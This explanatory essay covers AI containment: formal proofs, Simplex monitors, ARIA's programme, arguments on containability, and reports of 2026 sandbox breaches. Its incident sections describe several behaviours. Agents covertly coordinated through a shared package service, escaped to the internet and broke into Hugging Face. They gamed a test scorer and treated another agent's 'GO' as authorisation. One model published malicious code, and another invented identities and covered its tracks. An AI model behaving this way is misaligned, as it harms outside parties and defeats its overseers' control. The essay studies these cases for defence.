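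Machine-checked proofs are the clearest example of useful work for a confined AI. The AI writes a program and a proof that it has some property, such as never sending two contradictory commands. The proof is in a formal language in which every step must follow from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. A small trusted program, called the kernel, checks each step. If the kernel accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a hostile AI wrote it. Nobody has to read the proof, so the AI can't use it to persuade anyone.

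A proof covers cases that tests would miss. A function with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, about 18 billion billion. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take more than 580,000 years. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, programme director David Dalrymple argues that a proof-checking kernel is also much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests. The AI could write a program that handles only the test cases, but a proof has to hold for every case.

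The checker can't detect a mistake in the requirement itself. Suppose engineers require that the program never open breaker 12 while line C is out of service. A program that opens breaker 11 instead might cause the same blackout and still pass. The checker also doesn't test the engineers' assumptions. If the program gets the status of line C from a tampered note, the city can lose power even though the proof is valid.

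Someone also has to confirm that the proof applies to the software in use, since a substation may be running an older version. In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for an ARIA programme, Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. A flaw in the kernel or its axioms would undermine every proof that depends on it.

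Even so, proofs have worked well in practice. Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the system. AI could remove much of that effort.

### Simplex: an untrusted controller with a reliable backup

Ammann doubts that anyone can find a conventional proof that a neural network controlling a power grid will keep the grid stable. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, avoids the need for such a proof. It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

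Simplex has three parts: an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor. They repeat the same steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller reads the state of the system and proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts what the action would do, allowing for the largest possible error in its prediction.
3. If the system would stay safe and recoverable, the monitor lets the action through. "Recoverable" means that the verified controller could take over at that point and keep the system safe from then on.
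4. Otherwise the verified controller takes over. It hands control back once the system is well away from danger.

The system starts in a recoverable state, and every action the monitor accepts leads to another recoverable state. So whenever the monitor rejects an action, the verified controller takes over in a state it can handle, even if the untrusted controller is trying to cause damage.

Suppose a grid's voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, and the verified controller can hold it anywhere in that range. In one step, the voltage can shift by up to 0.01 beyond what the monitor predicts. The monitor must therefore keep predictions at least 0.01 away from each limit, and accepts only proposals that it predicts will land between 0.96 and 1.04:

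| Predicted voltage | Where it could really land | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.030 | 1.020 to 1.040 | Accept |
| 1.040 | 1.030 to 1.050 | Accept, with nothing to spare |
| 1.045 | 1.035 to 1.055 | Reject |
| 0.955 | 0.945 to 0.965 | Reject |

A slower verified backup controller leaves the untrusted controller a narrower operating range. If the voltage could drift another 0.012 before the backup stopped it, the monitor could accept only predictions between 0.972 and 1.028, and the untrusted controller would lose 30 per cent of its range.

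Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested a Simplex design on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The voltage from the solar panels had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. Their monitor switched to the backup when the largest possible change in one step could take the voltage past a limit.

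Damare and colleagues first gave control to a dummy program that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched to the backup at 492.1 volts on average, about three steps, or nine milliseconds, before the program would have exceeded the limit of 494.4 volts. In another test, a neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the backup. The monitor never intervened in those runs, so the safety mechanism did not reduce performance. When they searched for inputs that would make the network propose a dangerous action, the backup took over in time.

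These results come from a simulator, and the guarantee depends on how accurately its equations describe the real system. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so that a backup designed for the intact system no longer works. A storm that brings down a power line could do this to a grid just when the backup is most needed. *RSimplex* proposes a more robust design for such cases.

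Engineers also have to estimate which states are recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) points out that Simplex's practical value depends on how cautious this estimate is. If it is too cautious, the monitor will keep switching to the backup and waste the better controller's abilities.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried the approach on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. They treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition, and keep the sensors, motors and monitor in a separate virtual machine that the network can't control. They caution that repeated switching between two controllers can make a system unstable, as can delays between the two virtual machines. Damare and colleagues also had a problem with delay. Their neural network ran on a distant computer, and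 its commands took 4.34 milliseconds to arrive when each step lasted 3.2 milliseconds, so every command was one step late.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes Simplex as separating capability from authority, because even a very capable controller can act only while the safety mechanism permits it. This separation is harder to achieve with a language model that gives advice, because no equation predicts how its advice will affect a factory. *ADMITBench* (2026) applies the principle in tests where a language model proposes industrial actions and an independent evaluator decides whether they are admissible. It does not claim the formal guarantees of a verified Simplex system.

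### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began as an attempt to build such guarantees for advanced AI. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within agreed limits. AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of the surroundings and a definition of harm. Other AI models would search for proofs that the chance of harm stayed below a chosen level, and developers would train a controller that was easy to verify. A backup would take over if verification failed, much as in Simplex.

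Dalrymple suggested several possible uses in energy, including deciding minute by minute how much each power station should produce, forecasting demand, keeping network models up to date as people install solar panels, and planning new transmission lines. One of the funded projects, SAGEflex at the University of Oxford, studies how AI could coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. It aims to give grid operators the confidence to adopt such systems (University of Oxford, 2025). PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two results from 2026: a method of coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by adjusting their power use.

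In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's £18 million machine-learning part, because Dalrymple expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems such as grids, although existing projects could run to their scheduled end. Ammann, who took over as director, published a revised plan in May 2026 that puts cybersecurity first. Energy remains on the list of later uses, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, with no decision yet on another call for applications.

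By late November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme listed eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million of its £59 million total. They test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA also plans to have a separate team attack each verified system, which is sensible because a proof checker doesn't cover everything. The work could still help utilities, since Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections in power grids and water systems. That firewall would protect a grid from intruders, whereas the original plan was to make an AI safe enough to help run the grid.

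### Would success undo the confinement?

An objection to giving a confined AI useful work is that each success gives its owners a reason to confine it less. If its plans for restoring power save an hour after every storm, somebody will ask how much faster restoration would be if the AI had a direct connection to the breakers.

The pressure to give a confined AI more access depends on its work. An AI that proves theorems needs the problem and the axioms, and an internet connection would add little. One that designs medicines needs a lot of information about chemistry and biology, and would learn faster if it could order its own experiments. An AI that helps win a war needs current information about people and events, and an army may lose if its rival gives its own AI more of that information.

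Some of the pressure to relax confinement comes from the need for better information, which owners can often provide without letting the AI control anything. If a utility copies measurements into the sandbox once an hour, they are half an hour old on average, a serious handicap in a storm. A live one-way feed removes the delay without giving the AI a way to reach the breakers. But the feed also gives attackers another way to mislead the AI, so the utility would need to repeat the test for low-stakes tasks.

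The history of Safeguarded AI supports the objection, because unrestricted models reached the market before the safer alternative was ready. Dalrymple hoped that rival developers could agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers if this kept more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI and the full solution took less than 15 years. Two years later, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. ARIA explained that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

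A single utility can keep to its limits on AI more easily, because it usually has no competitor and a regulator can enforce those limits. Any request to widen the AI's access, even one based on its good record, should start a new assessment. Ten thousand accurate summaries show that the AI summarises well, but not how it would behave if it could open a breaker. Temporary permissions should expire automatically, so that nobody has to remember to remove them.

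Simplex gives the utility another way to respond to pressure to loosen the limits. The voltage controller may only aim for values between 0.96 and 1.04 because the monitor's predictions can be off by 0.01. Managers might want to widen the range to between 0.955 and 1.045 because the controller has never caused trouble, but its record doesn't make the monitor's predictions more accurate. If engineers can show that the error is at most 0.005, the wider range is safe even with an untrusted controller.

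## Whether containment can be guaranteed

Simplex can guarantee safety only where equations predict a system's behaviour, and nobody has such equations for a general AI that writes code and talks to people. Sceptics argue that no container could reliably hold a sufficiently capable AI. They cite a mathematical limit on predicting what programs do, the weakness of human gatekeepers, and the undiscovered flaws in every computer system.

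### The argument from the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

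Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, used Turing's result to argue that containment is impossible. They call an AI containable if a control program can block it whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise. The control program therefore needs a harm test, which takes any program and its input and works out whether running it would harm anyone. Their proof has four steps:

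1. Suppose that a perfect harm test exists. It always finishes, and its answer is right for every program.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
3. The isolated run can't hurt anyone, so HaltHarm is harmful exactly if *T* stops.
4. Use the harm test on HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether *T* stops, so the harm test would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so a perfect harm test can't exist.

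For example, *T* might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and HaltHarm might open breaker 12 if the search succeeds. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The harm test would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether the program would open the breaker.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, including one like HaltHarm. If so, no control program could make the right decision about such a superintelligence every time.

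### What the proof leaves open

The proof concerns a test that must be correct for every possible program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), which also relies on the halting problem, notes that an algorithm may still give correct answers in some cases. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes confinement as unlikely to succeed, but acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs.

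Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 tiny programs that researchers believed, but couldn't prove, would run forever. These came up in the search for the five-state "busy beaver", the program with five states that writes the most symbols before stopping. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof, even though no general method can settle the question for every number of states.

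Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the control program to allow every harmless program. A stricter control program could accept only programs that come with a proof of safety. It would refuse the Goldbach program without having to decide whether its search succeeds, but it would also refuse many harmless programs, perhaps including most of the useful ones.

If a time limit stops HaltHarm after a million steps, the test can run an isolated copy for that long and check whether it reaches the harmful part. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that one pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, so in principle a computer could check its output for every possible input, though in practice there are far too many inputs to try. An AI agent runs the model repeatedly in a loop and may never finish, but a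 counter that stops it after a fixed number of steps solves that part of the problem.

Melo and colleagues also suggest checking each output as it appears. A "judge function" accepts or rejects it, and the system replaces a rejected output with a harmless one. This works for any model that is certain to finish running, but somebody has to write the judge function. That is easy if the rule is that no switching plan may put more than 100 megawatts on line B, but not if the rule is that no plan may harm anybody.

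They also propose building AI systems entirely from components and operations with proven properties. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that an AI meant to help with epidemics or poverty would have to take in far too much of the world for formal verification to work. This is a strong objection to proving that an AI is safe, but a much weaker one to proving properties of its container.

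### Proving the container instead of the AI

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove that the software between an AI and the outside world carries out only actions that comply with a written policy. They treat the AI as a procedure that might return any action from a fixed list, for any reason, so the proof holds however intelligent the AI is.

One formal proof covers PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. The agent may read files only in its own workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. A computer checked the proof for each route through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

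The control-room assistant's list might include reading measurements and displaying a plan, but no action that operates a breaker. A proof could then show that no sequence of requests through this software would open a breaker. The proof would not show that the assistant's plans were good, and Moon and Varshney exclude persuasion and deception from their guarantee for the same reason.

Like any sandbox, the verified software can stop only the effects that pass through it. The proof doesn't cover flaws in the operating system or the hardware, and Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the core of Linux that went undiscovered for nearly a decade. They recommend a conventional sandbox underneath the verified software.

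A policy can also restrict nothing without anyone noticing. Moon and Varshney had AI models write the formal specifications. In one experiment, a model that could see the software its specification was supposed to constrain left a field blank, so the rule about that field was true but had no effect. The specification still passed all three of their quality checks.

Alfonseca and colleagues' proof is sound for containment as they define it, and these replies do not refute it. But a utility only needs to know that one particular assistant can't send one particular kind of command, which a proof can establish under stated conditions. It doesn't need a test that recognises every harmful program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use billions of programs without proof that they are safe, but are unsure whether a superintelligence would deserve the same confidence.

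Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. They judge a program by its outputs, but a program could also leak a secret while it runs, for instance by briefly writing it in memory where someone else can read it. Two programs can therefore give identical outputs when only one is contained. Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues cite, covers only properties that depend on a program's outputs, so Fox concludes that whether containment is decidable is still an open question. He nevertheless expects containment to prove undecidable, partly because an AI might talk a person into releasing it.

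### Talking a gatekeeper round

In 2002, Yudkowsky began running role-playing games to test whether a boxed AI could persuade a person to release it. He played the AI in a text chat, and a volunteer gatekeeper could win by refusing to let him out. According to Fox, Yudkowsky got out in three of five games, and someone named Corwin had similar results on a larger scale.

Three successes in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Yudkowsky also kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can examine what persuaded the gatekeepers. Releasing a pretend AI hurts no one, so a volunteer might do it just because an argument was clever. But the "AI" was only a person, and a more capable machine might do better. The games show that some people will give in even when all they have to do is refuse, but not how often a trained operator would.

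Experiments with real models have been larger. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or the model. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without that information, it did about as well as a person. This supports the old advice to hide the staff's personal details from a confined AI.

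Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or people with a cash incentive try to steer participants towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. Participants chose the answer that the AI favoured about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the human persuaders. Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments with much more capable ones. But neither experiment measured whether a model can get a person to break a security rule. Someone taking a quiz has little reason to resist advice, whereas an operator may have strict instructions and a lot to lose.

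An AI that persuades one person achieves little if several people have to approve its release, as in Guillotine. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, a catalogue of containment methods, Turchin (2021) adds supervisors outside the conversation and delays that give people time to reconsider. He also points out that the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's games knew the AI wanted to leave. In a real laboratory, an AI's attempt to talk its way out should be enough to get it switched off.

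That tripwire works only if the attempt is recognisable. An AI might never mention its containment and instead recommend a repair that involves connecting a cable.

### How much extra layers help

Laboratories also rely on technical barriers, all of which may have flaws that nobody knows about. The usual answer is to use several. If three layers each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

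0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Suppose, however, that a flaw shared by all the layers has a one in 1,000 chance of letting the AI straight through. The total becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 1,000. The shared flaw makes the container roughly 1,000 times less reliable than the first calculation suggests, and further layers hardly help:

| Number of layers | Chance of escape if failures are independent | Chance with the shared flaw |
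|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Once a laboratory has three layers, adding a fourth barely reduces the risk, but halving the chance of the shared flaw can halve it. The laboratory should therefore look for whatever the layers have in common. They might run on the same kind of processor, receive updates from the same supplier, or be controlled by the same administrator, who could switch them all off by mistake. Nobody can measure the chance of a flaw that nobody has found, so in any real calculation the figure of one in 1,000 would be a guess.

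### Turchin's model of a nuclear plant

Turchin bases his containment system on nuclear power stations, which combine a reactor design that resists runaway reactions with emergency shutdown, a containment building and plans for evacuation. His system has four levels:

- **Safe design** gives the AI goals and an architecture that make trouble less likely.
- **Monitoring** keeps the AI from improving itself without limit and shuts it down if it turns against its owners.
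- **Isolation** is the box itself.
- **Last-resort measures** are meant to stop an AI that has already escaped, for example with data designed to make it halt.

Turchin puts most of his hope in monitoring. An AI can't hide its plans until it has decided to hide them, so that decision might be briefly visible to a program that reads its reasoning. He concedes that this requires readable reasoning, which the neural networks of 2021 did not provide. He gives isolation only about a 10 per cent chance of stopping a malevolent AI.

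Weak measures can be effective in combination. In Turchin's example, 30 measures that each have an independent 90 per cent chance of failing would all fail together only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). But he also reports an objection, which he attributes to Yudkowsky, that an AI capable enough to defeat one measure may be capable enough to defeat them all. Suppose nine in ten AIs could get past every measure and the tenth could get past none. Each measure would still fail 90 per cent of the time, but so would the whole system. The nuclear comparison is weak for the same reason, because an AI, unlike neutrons, could look for gaps in its containment.

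Turchin therefore doubts that his system would hold much beyond human-level AI. He guesses intuitively that it might work for an AI equivalent to about ten people working together, but that one equivalent to more than 1,000 would break most of the defences. The system's purpose would be to stop a human-level AI from becoming superintelligent, because the system could not contain a superintelligent AI.

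He thinks even a human-level AI would eventually get out, so he wants owners to limit how often they use it. If each question carries a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, they can ask 1,000 questions and still have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. A thousand questions might be enough for a few great scientific problems. A control room that asked 200 questions a day would reach that number in five days, and its chance of avoiding disaster for 50 days would be 37 per cent.

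### The case that boxing is easier

Many arguments against boxing start with an AI that is already superintelligent and knows a great deal about its guards. Defenders of boxing reply that developers have some control over both how intelligent the AI is and what it knows about its guards.

A confined AI that is not yet superintelligent would have to improve itself with limited computing power while hiding the improvement, and Turchin observes that these aims conflict. An AI that built a model of itself to test changes would more than double its use of computing power, which even a simple meter could detect. So the box might only have to hold an AI of roughly human ability, for as long as the monitoring works.

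Another defence relies on controlling what the AI can learn. A laboratory could train an AI only on abstract problems in mathematics and science, and run it without a clock, a network connection or any source of randomness, so that the same input always produced the same output. The AI would receive only the information the laboratory chose to supply, apart from rare hardware errors, which are random and reveal almost nothing. An AI that had never learned that people exist would find it very hard to manipulate them. Defenders add that these restrictions barely slow the program down, so even a selfish developer might accept them.

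Containment limits an AI's usefulness less by slowing it down than by withholding knowledge of the world, which most useful work requires. The AI may also learn something about human technology and psychology from the problems it is given, since people chose and worded them.

The defence is convincing for a theorem prover but much less so for the control-room assistant, which has to read engineers' notes and answer in plain English.

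### An AI with the goal of being switched off

Tripwires usually have to catch an AI that is trying to avoid them. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops an earlier idea for getting the AI to cooperate, which is to give it the main goal of being shut down. As long as it couldn't reach the off switch, it would settle for being useful to people.

He imagines two sandboxes, one inside the other. The outer one is as strong as possible, and the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any AI with worrying abilities can get out of it and reach an off switch just outside. To detect internet access, for example, the developers could set up a public web page and tell the AI that a single visit will switch it off. An AI that gained open access to the web would then visit that page. To detect a talent for manipulation, they could let the AI out of the inner sandbox if it solves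 puzzles about what other people are thinking. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating the staff.

Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which developers would never create a dangerous AI:

- For every dangerous combination of abilities, a lower level of ability is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
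- That AI escapes the inner sandbox at once and presses the switch.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but Conitzer considers them demanding and gives several reasons they might fail. Developers may not anticipate every dangerous ability, or an AI's abilities may jump past the level developers meant to test. The AI might not adopt the goal of shutting itself down, or might pursue it destructively, for instance by first releasing other AIs to make sure that it stays off. That goal is simpler to specify than human values, so developers might find it easier to instil, but they would still have to check that they had succeeded.

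The scheme would also be awkward for a power grid. Conitzer describes an AI that fails to reach the switch for years, while people come to depend on it, and then succeeds. If this happened to the control-room assistant during a storm, the operators would lose the assistant when they needed it most.

The fourth assumption may be the least realistic. An AI that keeps switching itself off does no work, and its owners can fix this by strengthening the inner sandbox. Conitzer worries that competing developers would keep doing this, accepting a more capable AI each time, until one escaped the outer sandbox too.

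## Breaches of test environments in 2026

In Conitzer's scheme, an AI's escape from its inner sandbox serves as a warning to its developers to stop. OpenAI had a similar warning in May 2026, when agents in training reached the internet from their environments without permission. Training and testing continued, and in July agents running a model from that period broke into Hugging Face.

Other developers then searched their own records and found more breaches, with different causes. OpenAI's agents got through an existing boundary. In test environments that Irregular had built for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, an internet connection had been left open by mistake. AISI had opened its connection on purpose.

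### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents worked in isolated virtual computers. For many tasks they had no internet access, but they could install software from an internal package service, which fetched it from outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used this service as a message board.

According to the technical report that OpenAI published with its summary, the breach began on 8 May, when an agent received an ordinary spreadsheet task that relied on online files it couldn't open. The agent tried to reach them through the package service and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file of protein data left a note there asking for it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had used the shared information to reach the internet.

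In Lampson's terms, the package service had become a storage channel. OpenAI had separated the agents' computers from one another but had given many of the agents the same login to it.

An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to break into software and retrieve hidden data. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package service, and OpenAI took the service offline the next day. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, although the leaders of the response did not yet understand what the message board meant. Agents regained internet access on 8 July.

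Agents that were stuck on ExploitGym guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords for other services. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, stored files in a stranger's account at another company, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

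Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, about activity on its internal network. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

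### What drove the agents

OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days of work at the company for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the results.

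They gained nothing from it. Some agents had read that the public version of the test also checks how an agent obtained its answer, so they kept looking for a more convincing answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check.

Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the problem. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

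(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Agents also accepted instructions from one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. A rule that an agent must wait for approval gives very little protection if the agent will accept approval from another agent. Several other agents judged the attack unethical and refused to join.

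The breach is the clearest case so far of a boundary that was in place but failed. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service. On 9 July, after an agent had taken over the machine that ran its sandbox, OpenAI's network controls still blocked its attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got out through the package service, which the network controls permitted.

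Any service that a confined agent is allowed to use is part of the boundary. If every sandbox shares that service, it is a common point of failure that makes extra layers nearly worthless. Many industrial plants have a similar shared service, the server that distributes software updates. If a utility confines its control-room assistant but lets it fetch updates from that server, the utility should assume that the assistant may one day control the server, and put a separate barrier between the server and the circuit breakers.

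### Open connections in Irregular's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three breaches, all in environments built by Irregular. Each time, Claude's task was to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

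Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, identified the three breaches the next day and announced them on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The first search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth breach, from January, while gathering material for METR.

| Model | What it did to real systems | How it responded to signs that they were real |
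|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, reached a database of customer data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software registry, which 15 systems ran within about an hour | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the company was real |
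| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

In July, Anthropic considered these breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been wrongly told that nothing around it was real. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

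The change is based partly on an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited what it could see. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly behaved the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also restarted the internal research model, and it continued its attack in most of the new runs, so its decision to stop originally may have been luck.

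In July, Anthropic suggested that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the breaches. The later experiment makes that less certain for Mythos 5, though Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Accurate instructions help, but a laboratory should still close the connection.

### How many breaches were there?

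Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also broke into a real website with the same name as Irregular's fictional company. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's tests. Irregular told Semafor that this was not a sandbox escape, which is fair, since the models left through an open connection.

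Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the disclosures to one scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee steal company data. Irregular had checked that the company's name was fictional but missed a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the model internal addresses for its target, but in a few runs it targeted the real domain instead.

This explains the clash of names but not all of Anthropic's findings, since its first three breaches came from three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts criticised Irregular for leaving key questions open, and that Irregular's account did not give the total number of incidents.

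The companies also give slightly different accounts of the open connection. Irregular calls it unintentional. A source told Axios that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on how to run them. Each side may have thought the other was responsible for keeping the models away from real targets.

A misconfigured boundary is little evidence of how strong a sandbox can be, because the sandbox was never closed. It is also the easiest failure to prevent. Before each run, someone can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and cancel the test if the connection succeeds. Irregular also plans to recheck its fictional names before every run, because someone may register a matching domain at any time. Utilities that buy AI from a vendor divide responsibility in the same way, so the contract should name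 the person who checks the connection.

### AISI's tests on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in July. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' misuse filters. A virtual machine protected AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it.

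In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5 to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

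The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected that it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had not specifically told the agents not to deceive people or use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

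EDRM (2026), a legal-technology organisation, warns against confusing out-of-scope behaviour with a sandbox escape. The distinction matters for the remedy, because a stronger virtual machine would have made no difference here. AISI's virtual machine protected AISI but no one else. Only the models' restraint and outsiders' caution protected people outside AISI.

The way to fix a missing boundary is to decide which destinations the AI needs and block the rest. A utility could easily repeat AISI's mistake by giving its assistant open web access to look up equipment manuals. The assistant could instead use copies of the manuals stored inside the sandbox.

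### How long the breaches went unnoticed

| Case | First known breach | When the developer or tester understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's live-internet runs | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three breaches | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | January | August | About 7 months |

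AISI was quickest because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the monitoring was not designed to follow the test as it ran, and the agents had already been active for three days.

OpenAI had a more specialised monitoring tool but wasn't using it on these tests. The tool uses a second model to check a reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out, for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors of this kind would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.

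According to Anthropic, its new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have caught the other breaches but missed Mythos 5's, because the model's persuasive argument that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. Babcock and colleagues' semantic tripwires would have the same weakness. A technical tripwire that reacts to any connection outside an approved list would go off whatever the model argued. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, catch these behaviours reliably.

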